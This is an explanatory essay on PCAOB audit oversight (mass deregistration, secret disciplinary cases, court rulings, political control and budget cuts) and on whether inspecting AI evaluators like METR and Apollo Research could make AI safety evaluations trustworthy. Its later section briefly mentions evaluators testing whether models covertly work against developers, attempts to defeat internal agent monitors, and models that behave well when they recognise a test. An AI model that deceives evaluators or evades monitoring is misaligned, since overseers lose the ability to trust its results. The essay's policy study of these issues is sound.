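In November 2026 the PCAOB acted against the registrations of 97 firms, more likely to clean up the register than to remove bad auditors. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) calls the action the "largest mass revocation" in the board's history.

Revocation is a disciplinary penalty that the PCAOB imposes after proceedings against a particular firm, and it bars the firm from taking any part in issuers' audits. The PCAOB issued 37 public disciplinary orders in all of 2025, so opening and finishing 97 revocation cases together would be very unusual.

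A rule the board adopted in November 2024, Rule 2107(h), offers a much simpler route. If a firm neither files its annual report nor pays its annual fee for two years in a row, the PCAOB can treat its silence as a request to withdraw:

1. The PCAOB writes to the firm's registered contact and then posts a notice on its website.
2. The firm has 60 days to stop the process by email.
3. If it does not reply, the board can remove it from the register. The PCAOB records a withdrawal, not a disciplinary sanction.

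The timing fits, because the board designed the rule to apply first to firms that missed their filings and fees for both 2025 and 2026, with removals possible from the autumn of 2026. The number also fits, because 80 firms had missed both obligations for the two latest years as of August 2024, and the total had been growing.

Those 80 firms were almost all inactive. PCAOB staff found that none had recently issued an audit report for an issuer, and 79 showed no sign of a substantial role in another firm's audit. Staff believed some were defunct and others were sole practitioners who had died. Thirteen had filed no reports and paid no fees for 14 years. The board had previously brought more than three dozen cases over missing reports and fees, but thought bringing another 80 would take a disproportionate amount of its time.

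The 97 firms are therefore very likely to be mostly dormant and to face removal for missed paperwork rather than bad audits. Some may not have lost their registration yet. The headline of O'Bannon's article has the word "strips", but the web link describes a warning of "pending loss". If the November announcement was the notice that accompanies the 60-day period, any firm that still wants to audit issuers has until early January 2027 to stop the process by email.

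Anyone with the list of names could check whether the firms were active, because a firm that issues an audit report for an issuer must file a form with the PCAOB identifying the audit. If all 97 are inactive, removing them from the end-2025 register would cut the share of inactive firms from 60 to 57 percent without changing any company's audit.

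## Secret disciplinary cases and political control of the regulator

PCAOB inspectors can criticise an audit firm, but the PCAOB must bring a disciplinary case to fine the firm or stop it from auditing issuers. The law keeps these cases secret until they end, and the SEC can at any time replace the board members who decide whether to bring them.

### How a disciplinary case runs

A case begins with a private investigation, in which PCAOB staff can demand documents and testimony from the audit firm. They can also ask the firm's clients for documents and, if a client refuses, ask the SEC for a subpoena. An investigator may therefore see the company ledgers that inspectors cannot. Modesti (2010), in *The Need for Transparency in PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings*, a speech by the PCAOB's enforcement director at the time, describes what happens next:

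1. Staff generally tell the firm which charges they are considering, and the firm can reply in writing.
2. The board reads the reply and the staff's recommendation, then votes on whether to bring a case.
3. The firm either settles or defends itself before a hearing officer, who hears witnesses and issues a decision.
4. The losing side can appeal to the board.
5. If the board rules against the firm, the firm can appeal to the SEC.

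A firm that loses at the SEC can still go to a federal court of appeals.

Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*15 USC 7215*) closes PCAOB disciplinary hearings to the public unless the PCAOB finds good cause to open them and the accused agrees. An appeal to the SEC automatically suspends the penalty. The PCAOB can announce the penalty only after the suspension ends, and cases it loses stay secret permanently.

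For a single act of negligence, the law lets the board censure auditors, require training, or fine a person up to $100,000 and a firm up to $2 million for each violation. The board can suspend or expel auditors, or fine a person up to $750,000 and a firm up to $15 million, only if they acted intentionally or recklessly or were repeatedly negligent. These limits rise with inflation.

### The auditor who kept signing

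James Gately was the only employee of his audit firm in Florida. For much of 2007, PCAOB inspectors tried to arrange an inspection, and Gately kept postponing it, citing problems including a stolen computer and a house fire. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Gately & Associates, LLC* (2010), he never gave inspectors the files on the two clients they had selected. In February 2008 he signed audit reports for both clients.

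| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The PCAOB opens a disciplinary case for failure to cooperate |
| June 2009 | Gately appeals to the SEC, after the board has voted to expel him and his firm |
| October 2009 | The SEC decides to hear the appeal in public |
| August 2010 | The SEC upholds the expulsion |

Modesti says the firm issued 29 more audit reports on public companies after the case began and before the charges became public. Nobody established that those audits were bad, because the case concerned only the firm's refusal to be inspected. But the companies' shareholders would surely have wanted to know about that refusal.

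The secrecy was slightly less complete than Modesti suggests. In its *Order Denying Request for Non-Public Hearing* (2009), the SEC ruled that its own reviews of PCAOB cases are normally public. For the 18 months before that order was issued in October 2009, outsiders had no way to know that the PCAOB had disciplined Gately. From then on, anyone who found the order could learn that it had, but not what the charges were.

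In a later case involving worse conduct, the PCAOB sanctioned the firm Kabani in 2015. Kabani appealed to the SEC and then to a federal court, which rejected its petition in 2018. The court cited backdated sign-offs and altered computer records as signs of an attempted cover-up. William Ryan, a PCAOB enforcement official, said Kabani had wanted to stay in business while keeping the allegations quiet, according to Soyoung Ho's *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*.

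### Why a firm fights a case it expects to lose

Suppose a small firm earns $300,000 a year from its issuer clients and faces certain expulsion. If it settles now, that income stops. If it spends $100,000 a year on lawyers and the case lasts two and a half years, it gains

2.5 × ($300,000 − $100,000) = $500,000

even though it loses in the end. Now suppose the charges are public from the start and four-fifths of its clients leave at once. The same defence would cost the firm more than it earned:

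2.5 × ($60,000 − $100,000) = −$100,000.

If disciplinary proceedings were public, a guilty firm would do better to settle. The auditing profession's main objection to publicity is that it might also force innocent firms to settle.

Delay also helps firms that expect to survive, because they can dismiss a fault as old news by the time it becomes public. Drawn-out cases also take up the PCAOB's staff time. By 2010, its staff had spent over 17,000 hours litigating three cases against partners at major international firms, and two were still unresolved.

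Few public cases have gone this far. All but one of the disciplinary actions finalised in 2025 were settlements, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, but that figure leaves out pending cases and cases the PCAOB lost. A firm can also use the threat of a long secret fight to get a milder settlement, so secrecy may affect many cases that never reach a hearing.

### The argument over secrecy

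Auditors depend on their reputations, which an accusation can ruin before anyone proves it. In 2012 Barry Melancon, the head of the AICPA, told a House subcommittee that Congress had closed disciplinary proceedings to the public for this reason. Arthur Andersen's collapse supports his point. The firm collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

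Gary Gensler, a Senate adviser when Congress wrote the law and later chairman of the SEC, gave a further reason in 2022. Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC Chair Gensler Gives Ambiguous Response* that, according to Gensler, legislators gave the PCAOB a somewhat different role because they knew the SEC and the Justice Department could still bring public cases.

Confidentiality may also make firms more willing to cooperate. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* quotes the PCAOB as saying its programmes work better when firms engage constructively. This is a good reason to keep inspections and investigations private, and the PCAOB has never asked Congress to make them public. It is a weaker reason to keep formal charges secret, because by then the firm and the PCAOB are already opponents.

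Supporters of open proceedings point out that the board brings charges only after an investigation, a chance to reply and a vote. Public charges could also show other auditors what conduct to avoid, years before a case ends. And the public could judge the PCAOB, which can now lose a weak case without their knowing. Ryan, whose own division would face that scrutiny, said it should be "held to account" when it loses.

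The SEC once had a similar problem because it heard cases against accountants in private, and some cases against the major firms took many years. It made its proceedings public in 1989, and its former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, says investors and the public have suffered no harm since. His claim does not fully address the profession's concern, which is harm to auditors. A count of auditors who lost their clients after SEC charges that later failed would be better evidence.

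As a compromise, Congress could also have the PCAOB publish a case once the hearing officer has ruled. An innocent auditor would have a chance to win before the charges became public, and a guilty one could no longer keep the case secret through two rounds of appeals.

In August 2010, the PCAOB asked Congress to make its disciplinary proceedings public from the start. Senators Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2011 and have kept reintroducing it. When he did so in 2017, Reed (2017) named the SEC, the Labor Department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation among the bodies whose proceedings are already public. The 2023 version got no further than the Senate Banking Committee, according to LegiScan's *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). The latest version, the *PCAOB Enforcement Transparency Act of 2025* (2025), would make hearings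 public unless the board decided otherwise. The AICPA and the Big Four have lobbied against the change, and Erica Williams, as PCAOB chair, declined to take a position.

### What happens after a public sanction

A sanction may deter other auditors, but only once they hear about it. Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang (2023) tested for deterrence in *Does PCAOB Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?*, using every enforcement action on the PCAOB's website from 2005 to 2015. They checked whether auditors the PCAOB had not sanctioned then audited fewer accounts that clients later restated.

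Walker's *On Closer Inspection* reports research that found no general improvement after PCAOB sanctions. Small firms did improve after the PCAOB sanctioned another small firm in the same metropolitan area, and offices of large firms improved after it sanctioned another office of their own firm, wherever that office was.

Researchers who find no overall effect and then divide the sample into groups will sometimes find an effect by chance. But auditors responded more strongly when the sanction received more news coverage and when they were closer to the sanctioned firm, as one would expect if the sanction caused the improvement. The results also suggest that auditors improve when they hear about a case, so a law that delays the news by two or three years would also delay the improvement.

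The most closely studied sanction is the first against a Big Four firm, over Deloitte's audit of Ligand Pharmaceuticals' 2003 accounts. In December 2007 the PCAOB censured Deloitte, fined it $1 million and barred a former partner for at least two years, according to Hamilton (2007), in *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time*. Deloitte also agreed to change how it monitored its partners.

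*Client Stock Market Reaction to PCAOB Sanctions Against a Big 4 Auditor* (Dee, Lulseged and Zhang, 2011) found that the share prices of Deloitte's other clients fell on news of the sanction. Investors apparently took one bad audit as a sign of how the firm audited everyone. In Indonesia, by contrast, a study found some evidence that clients' shares rose when the PCAOB sanctioned EY's local firm, according to BINUS University's *PCAOB Sanction and Client Stock Market Reactions*. Investors may have expected the sanction to improve the firm's audits.

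Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, followed Deloitte for three years and found that, compared with the rest of the Big Four, it became less able to keep clients and attract new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. These losses probably hurt Deloitte far more than a $1 million fine. Muriel (2013) found in a doctoral dissertation that clients in industries that face many lawsuits, and clients that had used Deloitte for more than three years, were more likely to dismiss it after the sanction.

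Boone and colleagues found little or no difference in audit quality between Deloitte and the rest of the Big Four, before or after the sanction. Perhaps the Ligand audit was unusual and Deloitte had no wider problem to fix. The sanction may also have alarmed the other three firms into improving as much as Deloitte did, in which case comparing them would not reveal the improvement. The study is therefore better evidence that clients punish a sanctioned firm than that the sanction failed to improve audits.

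The effect on individual auditors seems weaker. Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions* describes a study of auditors whom regulators had found at fault. Of those still in public accounting when the researchers collected the data, 80 percent were partners. That figure excludes everyone who had left the profession, so it understates the consequences. But the researchers found no strong link between the seriousness of the misconduct and whether the auditor left, and they suggest that some firms overlook misconduct by people who are valuable to them.

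Most of this research covers a period of small fines. Under Williams, who was chair from January 2022 to July 2025, the PCAOB imposed $83 million of penalties in audit cases, or 76 percent of all such penalties since 2002. The median fine for a firm during her term was $75,000, compared with $20,000 over the PCAOB's whole history. Larger fines may deter more, but the studies that could test this use data from before fines increased.

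### Who can remove the board

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and rules, and can overturn or reduce its penalties. Congress originally gave the members some protection through fixed terms and a rule that the SEC could remove them only for good cause, such as abuse of authority.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that SEC commissioners could remove PCAOB members only for cause. The justices assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause, so a president who thought the PCAOB was doing a bad job had no effective way to change it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection violated the separation of powers. It left the rest of the law in place.

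SEC commissioners can therefore dismiss PCAOB members over policy. The SEC under Gensler removed the chairman, William Duhnke, in 2021 and replaced him with Williams. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman under President Trump in 2025, asked Williams to resign, and she left that July.

### Jury trials after *Jarkesy*

A newer constitutional dispute concerns the PCAOB's power to fine people. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that someone the SEC accuses of securities fraud has a right to a jury trial if the SEC seeks a fine. The SEC had been bringing such cases before its own judges. The PCAOB also uses hearing officers instead of juries, so an auditor facing a fine can make a similar argument. In 2024, unnamed auditors sued the PCAOB in federal courts in Texas and Washington, arguing that its disciplinary process was unconstitutional.

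The argument for a jury is stronger for some charges than for others. The Court emphasised that securities fraud resembles common-law fraud, which juries have always decided. A careless audit resembles professional negligence, which juries also decide. But failing to file a form with the PCAOB, or refusing to let inspectors in, has no obvious counterpart in the common law. The Court also relied heavily on the SEC's seeking money as a punishment. The PCAOB expelled Gately without fining him, so it could probably still bring a case like his even if auditors won the right to a jury over fines.

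An auditor who won the right to a federal trial would have to give up secrecy, because federal trials are public. A firm that mainly wants to keep its clients from learning about the case would prefer the PCAOB's closed hearing.

Private regulators face a related objection, that only the government may force a firm out of business. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, probably could not expel a member before the SEC could review the decision. The PCAOB is less exposed to this objection because any appeal to the SEC suspends the PCAOB's penalties. That suspension, which let Gately keep signing audit reports, may therefore help protect the PCAOB in court, and putting penalties into effect sooner could weaken that protection.

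### Staff who move between the firms and the regulator

Audit firms may also influence the PCAOB through its staff. Inspectors need to know auditing, so the PCAOB hires many people from the firms, and many later go back. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* notes that regulators who hope for a better job in the private sector may be less effective.

KPMG obtained leaked lists of PCAOB inspections. A PCAOB employee who joined the firm in 2015 brought confidential inspection information with him. KPMG later obtained more from people still at the PCAOB, one of whom was looking for a job at the firm. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019.

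Moves between the PCAOB and audit firms can also be useful. An inspector who joins a firm might teach it to do better audits, or merely to prepare files that inspectors like. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022) relate such moves to later inspection reports and to audit quality in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*. If a firm's inspection results improve after it hires inspectors but its clients restate their accounts as often as before, the firm has probably gained lenient treatment or tidier files. If restatements also fall, its audits have probably improved.

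The inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey said that finding more faults did little for their job prospects elsewhere. Such an inspector has no career reason to go easy on a firm and little reason to be tough on it.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In late April 2025, the House Financial Services Committee released a draft plan to close the PCAOB and move its inspections, enforcement and standard-setting to the SEC within a year (summarised in AICPA, 2025). The plan also barred the SEC from collecting the fees that fund the PCAOB, according to a letter on the website of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The SEC would have had to pay for inspections from its ordinary budget, in competition with its other work.

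Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB* reports that former PCAOB members wrote to Congress against the plan. In the Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*, Bill Gradison, a founding member and former Republican congressman, asked what the SEC would do less of to take on the PCAOB's work. In the same article, Nemit Shroff, who has researched foreign inspections and was a member of a PCAOB advisory group, said the PCAOB had played a major role in preventing another Enron. Shroff's claim is plausible but hard to test, because huge frauds were also rare before 2002 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made many other changes.

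House Republicans put the plan to abolish the PCAOB in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority if its provisions are mainly about money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the plan did not qualify, and it was removed from the bill. Senators never voted on whether the PCAOB should exist, so its survival is weak evidence of how much support it has.

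### The new board and the smaller budget

The SEC then used its existing powers. In January 2026 it halved board members' salaries and cut the enforcement division's budget by 15 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Targets Auditing Bad Actors With New Enforcement Team* (2026). It also named Demetrios Logothetis as chairman and replaced most of the other members. George Botic, acting chair since Williams left, stayed on the board and appears with the new members in Cohn (2026), *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*.

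The PCAOB's total budget grew by about 40 percent from 2022 to 2025, when it reached roughly $400 million, then fell by 9 percent in 2026. In November the board approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

The board has also reorganised the staff. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, Cohn reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). In November it divided the enforcement division into five units, which Umesh (2026) describes in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*:

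- Strategic risk, for audit failures linked to signs of fraud and major accounting problems.
- "Superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI, for the risks of using it in audits.
- Global network firms, for the largest firms and other complex cases.
- Non-affiliated firms, for smaller registered firms.
- International, for firms outside the United States.

Specialists may well build better cases, and the new structure does not look like a plan to stop enforcement. But the number of units is no guide to how many cases they will bring. Audit penalties totaled about $0.3 million in the five months after Williams left, compared with $17.3 million earlier in 2025. Part of that drop could be due to timing, since a few large settlements account for most of the money in any year.

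Because the PCAOB's disciplinary proceedings are secret, outsiders cannot see whether the new board has dropped cases it inherited, is still preparing them, or is fighting them before a hearing officer. If the proceedings were public, anyone could count the charges the board had brought since February 2026. The PCAOB could abandon a case without investors knowing, even if the firm involved knew.

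Under its strategic plan, the board aims enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, which should direct a smaller staff to the most harmful cases. But an auditor who signs an unsupported opinion causes no such damage if the accounts happen to be right, and no one could show that Gately had caused any. If auditors conclude that careless work will go unpunished unless a client fails, the threat of discipline will do less to prevent failures.

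The SEC is meanwhile building up its own capacity to discipline auditors. In August 2026 it created an enforcement unit for fraud and misconduct in accounting and auditing (Cohn 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*). It had already set up a group to pursue auditors, and King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* predicts that this group will lead cases the SEC would once have left to the PCAOB. Charges brought by the SEC would be public from the start, so the shift could make discipline more open without a change in the law. But the SEC has tended to pursue only the worst conduct by auditors, so lesser failures might go unpunished.

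### Absorption, lighter oversight or more independence

Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member from 2021 to January 2026, makes the fullest recent case for absorbing the PCAOB into the SEC in an article for the Cato Institute. She argues that a private corporation that can charge fees to more than 8,400 companies has little reason to limit its spending, and that Congress should control its budget as it does the SEC's. She adds that a merger would remove duplicate offices. If the two stay separate, she wants the SEC to take over enforcement and the PCAOB to split the jobs of chair and chief executive, because only the chair can call a board meeting.

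She also thinks the PCAOB punished trivial offences. From January 2022 to March 2025, about 27 percent of its enforcement orders were for minor infractions such as late forms, and these accounted for only 6 percent of the fines. Her most persuasive example is cases over forms filed a few days late, which do little to improve audits. Some filing rules do matter to investors, though, because the forms record who carried out an audit.

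Her complaint about spending is weaker. The SEC approved every budget she objects to, and in 2026 it approved a much smaller one. The PCAOB's budget grew because successive SEC majorities wanted it to, so its growth is not evidence that the spending was beyond control.

Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants draws the opposite conclusion about structure in Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026), arguing that the PCAOB should be independent of the party in power. She counts three overhauls of its leadership in less than ten years, each with new priorities, and says firms cannot plan their investments when the rules keep changing. She does agree with Ho that the PCAOB should leave minor errors alone.

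Investor groups put more weight on independence from the firms. The CFA Institute told Congress in 2025 that lax, underfunded oversight of auditors had helped cause the scandals of 2002. Botic said in December 2025 that investors would be worse off without the PCAOB's inspections, standards and disclosure rules, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*.

The PCAOB's independence would be hard to restore. Congress cannot simply bring back the protection from removal that the Supreme Court struck down. It could leave the board's fees outside the SEC's control, but then Ho's objection to unchecked spending would be correct.

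Neither side stresses how frequent changes of leadership affect deterrence. A disciplinary case often ends years after the audit, under a different board. Suppose a serious fault has a 10 percent chance of bringing a penalty under a strict board and a 2 percent chance under a lenient one. If auditors think each kind of board is equally likely to decide their case, they will expect a 6 percent chance whoever is in office today. A strict board then deters less than its record would suggest, and a lenient one does less damage at first. But if auditors come to think that leniency will last, the chance they expect falls to 2 percent, and a later strict board may need several years of cases to convince them otherwise.

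## Whether inspection would discipline AI evaluators

An AI evaluator tests an AI system, or examines how its developer handles safety, and reports the results to others. Like an auditor, it needs the cooperation of the company it examines and often bases its conclusions on evidence the public cannot see. Several people have proposed AI watchdogs modeled on those in finance, but their proposals would give the watchdogs different jobs.

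### Testing, auditing and inspecting

Suppose a developer says that its new AI model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Outsiders could check this in three ways.

| Job | What the outsider does | Nearest counterpart in accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Tries to get dangerous help from it | Checking one figure in a company's accounts |
| Auditing the developer | Checks whether the company's safeguards work as it says, who can switch them off, and how it handles models that only its own staff use | Auditing the company |
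| Inspecting the evaluator | Reads the tester's or auditor's file to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion | A PCAOB inspection |

PCAOB inspectors review auditors' work and do not audit companies themselves, so an AI regulator would follow that model only if it inspected evaluators. A new agency that tested models might do a lot of good, but it would be another evaluator, and the public would find its work as hard to judge as that of existing evaluators.

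### Who evaluates frontier AI, and who lets them in

METR, a nonprofit, is one of the busiest outside evaluators of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. METR's *Updates* lists eight pieces of work on Anthropic or OpenAI, two leading developers, between March and early November 2026, and six of them concerned Anthropic. Four of the eight were reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, two were tests of models before release, and two were attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies.

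METR gets its funding from donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Developers give it access to their models and free credits to use them. METR therefore depends on developers for access, though not for money, and a developer that disliked a report could withdraw that access.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

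OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work in November with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
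- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

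No official body inspects AI evaluators, and the company under review may see their work before the public does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

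METR has criticised Anthropic even though no inspector checks its work. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the report cited provided little evidence. That counts in METR's favour, but outsiders still cannot tell how thorough its less critical reviews were.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be independent at all. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if accountants' independence rules applied, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

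### Proposals for a watchdog

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and argued for an audit oversight board for AI. The researchers worried that auditors would go easy on companies that choose and pay them, and that companies could ignore the results or use them as advertising. They thought requiring audits was unlikely to achieve much without rules on auditors' independence, access and qualifications, and on what happens after the audit.

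Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose the closest copy of the PCAOB. Private auditors would test models and examine developers' safety and security practices. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them using standards subject to final government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations the new body might oversee. According to the paper, authorship does not imply endorsing every claim.

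The industry-funded watchdog under discussion since July 2026 would do a different job. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, say the White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days.

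They want any such body to separate defining "safe" from testing for it. Funders outside the industry would pay for the definition, and institutions that serve the public interest would do the testing. They would also like evaluation to become a profession with conflict-of-interest rules, rather than a route to a job at an AI company. That might make evaluators more independent, but it would not make anyone responsible for inspecting their files.

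### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. In December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
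| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of board members to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and none of the commitments provides for anyone to inspect them. The board committee comes closest to an inspector, since it could question the auditor much as a company's audit committee does. But it would be part of the company, and its job is to review the company's compliance.

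The January standards will not fill this gap either. In financial reporting, accounting standards cover how a company draws up its accounts, and auditing standards cover how much evidence an auditor needs before approving them. Minimum standards for safety controls are like accounting standards. They could set out what a developer should be doing, but not how many tests or interviews an AI auditor needs to conclude that the developer is doing it.

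Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to give the accord legal force. But at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The proposals and the accord cover the three jobs as follows:

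| | Testing models | Auditing developers | Inspecting evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues' oversight board | Left to auditors | Left to auditors | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | By private auditors | By private auditors | By the "auditor of auditors" |
| Hassabis's standards body | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Up to each company and its auditor | By the external auditor | No |

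### What an inspector would find in METR's Anthropic file

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

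METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on standard test scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

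The answer matters in practice because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could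 and could not discuss.

To judge whether the evidence supported those conclusions, an inspector would need a file containing at least:

- the data METR saw, including what Anthropic redacted, and the code that turned the data into estimates;
- notes of the interviews;
- analyses that METR tried and left out of the report;
- a record of how people checked the AI-assisted work, since METR spent most of its free tokens on analysing data;
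- drafts, and the correspondence with Anthropic about redactions and wording;
- declarations of conflicts of interest by everyone who worked on it.

The inspector would then need a standard to inspect against, and no binding one exists. The PCAOB's documentation rule could be adapted fairly easily to require that an experienced evaluator with no connection to the project be able to understand from the file what METR did, found and concluded. An inspector could also hold METR to its own policy of disclosing redactions and saying which findings depend on them.

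Deciding how much evidence is enough is much harder. An auditor promises reasonable assurance, a vague but demanding standard. METR called its 80 percent figure a guess and its judgment substantially uncertain, and nobody has decided how much evidence a published guess requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. If METR had stated a level, an inspector could have checked whether the work reached it.

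The equivalent of a Part I.A deficiency would be a conclusion that METR published without sufficient evidence. Suppose, as an illustration, that the 80 percent figure came from three enthusiastic engineers, and that the report left out two others whose notes in the file said AI had contributed much less. That would be a deficiency even if 80 percent later proved correct. If the true rate of improvement turned out to be 1.3 times the old one, that would not by itself be a deficiency, because METR had allowed for it. The redactions would not be a deficiency either, as long as METR had described their effect honestly.

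An inspector could read the redacted evidence and publish a verdict on METR's work without revealing Anthropic's secrets. PCAOB reports similarly describe faulty audits without naming the clients.

### Standards and records

When the PCAOB opened, it could adopt auditing standards that the profession had written over decades, but AI evaluation has no comparable standards. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. Verma, Padh and Thelisson also find in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that auditors of AI systems lack standard tools and metrics, and that developers often keep poor documentation.

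PCAOB inspectors judge the auditor's work, not the accounts themselves. A basic inspection of AI evaluators could do the same, so it could begin before the science of AI evaluation is settled. Inspectors could check whether evaluators kept their data, reported results that went against their conclusions and disclosed their conflicts of interest. This would catch careless or dishonest evaluators.

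Inspection would not catch a careful evaluator whose test does not work. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well as a result, the evaluator may have an excellent file and still reach the wrong conclusion, just as an auditor can after carefully checking forged loan records.

Keeping the file may be difficult as well. Auditors keep their own working papers, but embedded AI evaluators work on the developer's premises with material they may be unable to take away. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. An inspector would want the original interview notes, so contracts would have to let evaluators keep them or make the developer store them where an inspector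 could read them.

AI evaluations would be easier to inspect than audits in one respect. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the tested model, an inspector could rerun the evaluator's tests, whereas a PCAOB inspector cannot check the audited company's ledgers to see whether the auditor reached the right answer. AI models do not always respond the same way twice, but a large discrepancy between the original results and the rerun would be a good reason to look closer.

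### Too few evaluations to learn from

The largest audit firms each perform about 1,000 broadly similar audits a year. METR does far fewer projects, and they are of several different kinds, so an inspector would have trouble telling a pattern of mistakes from a single one.

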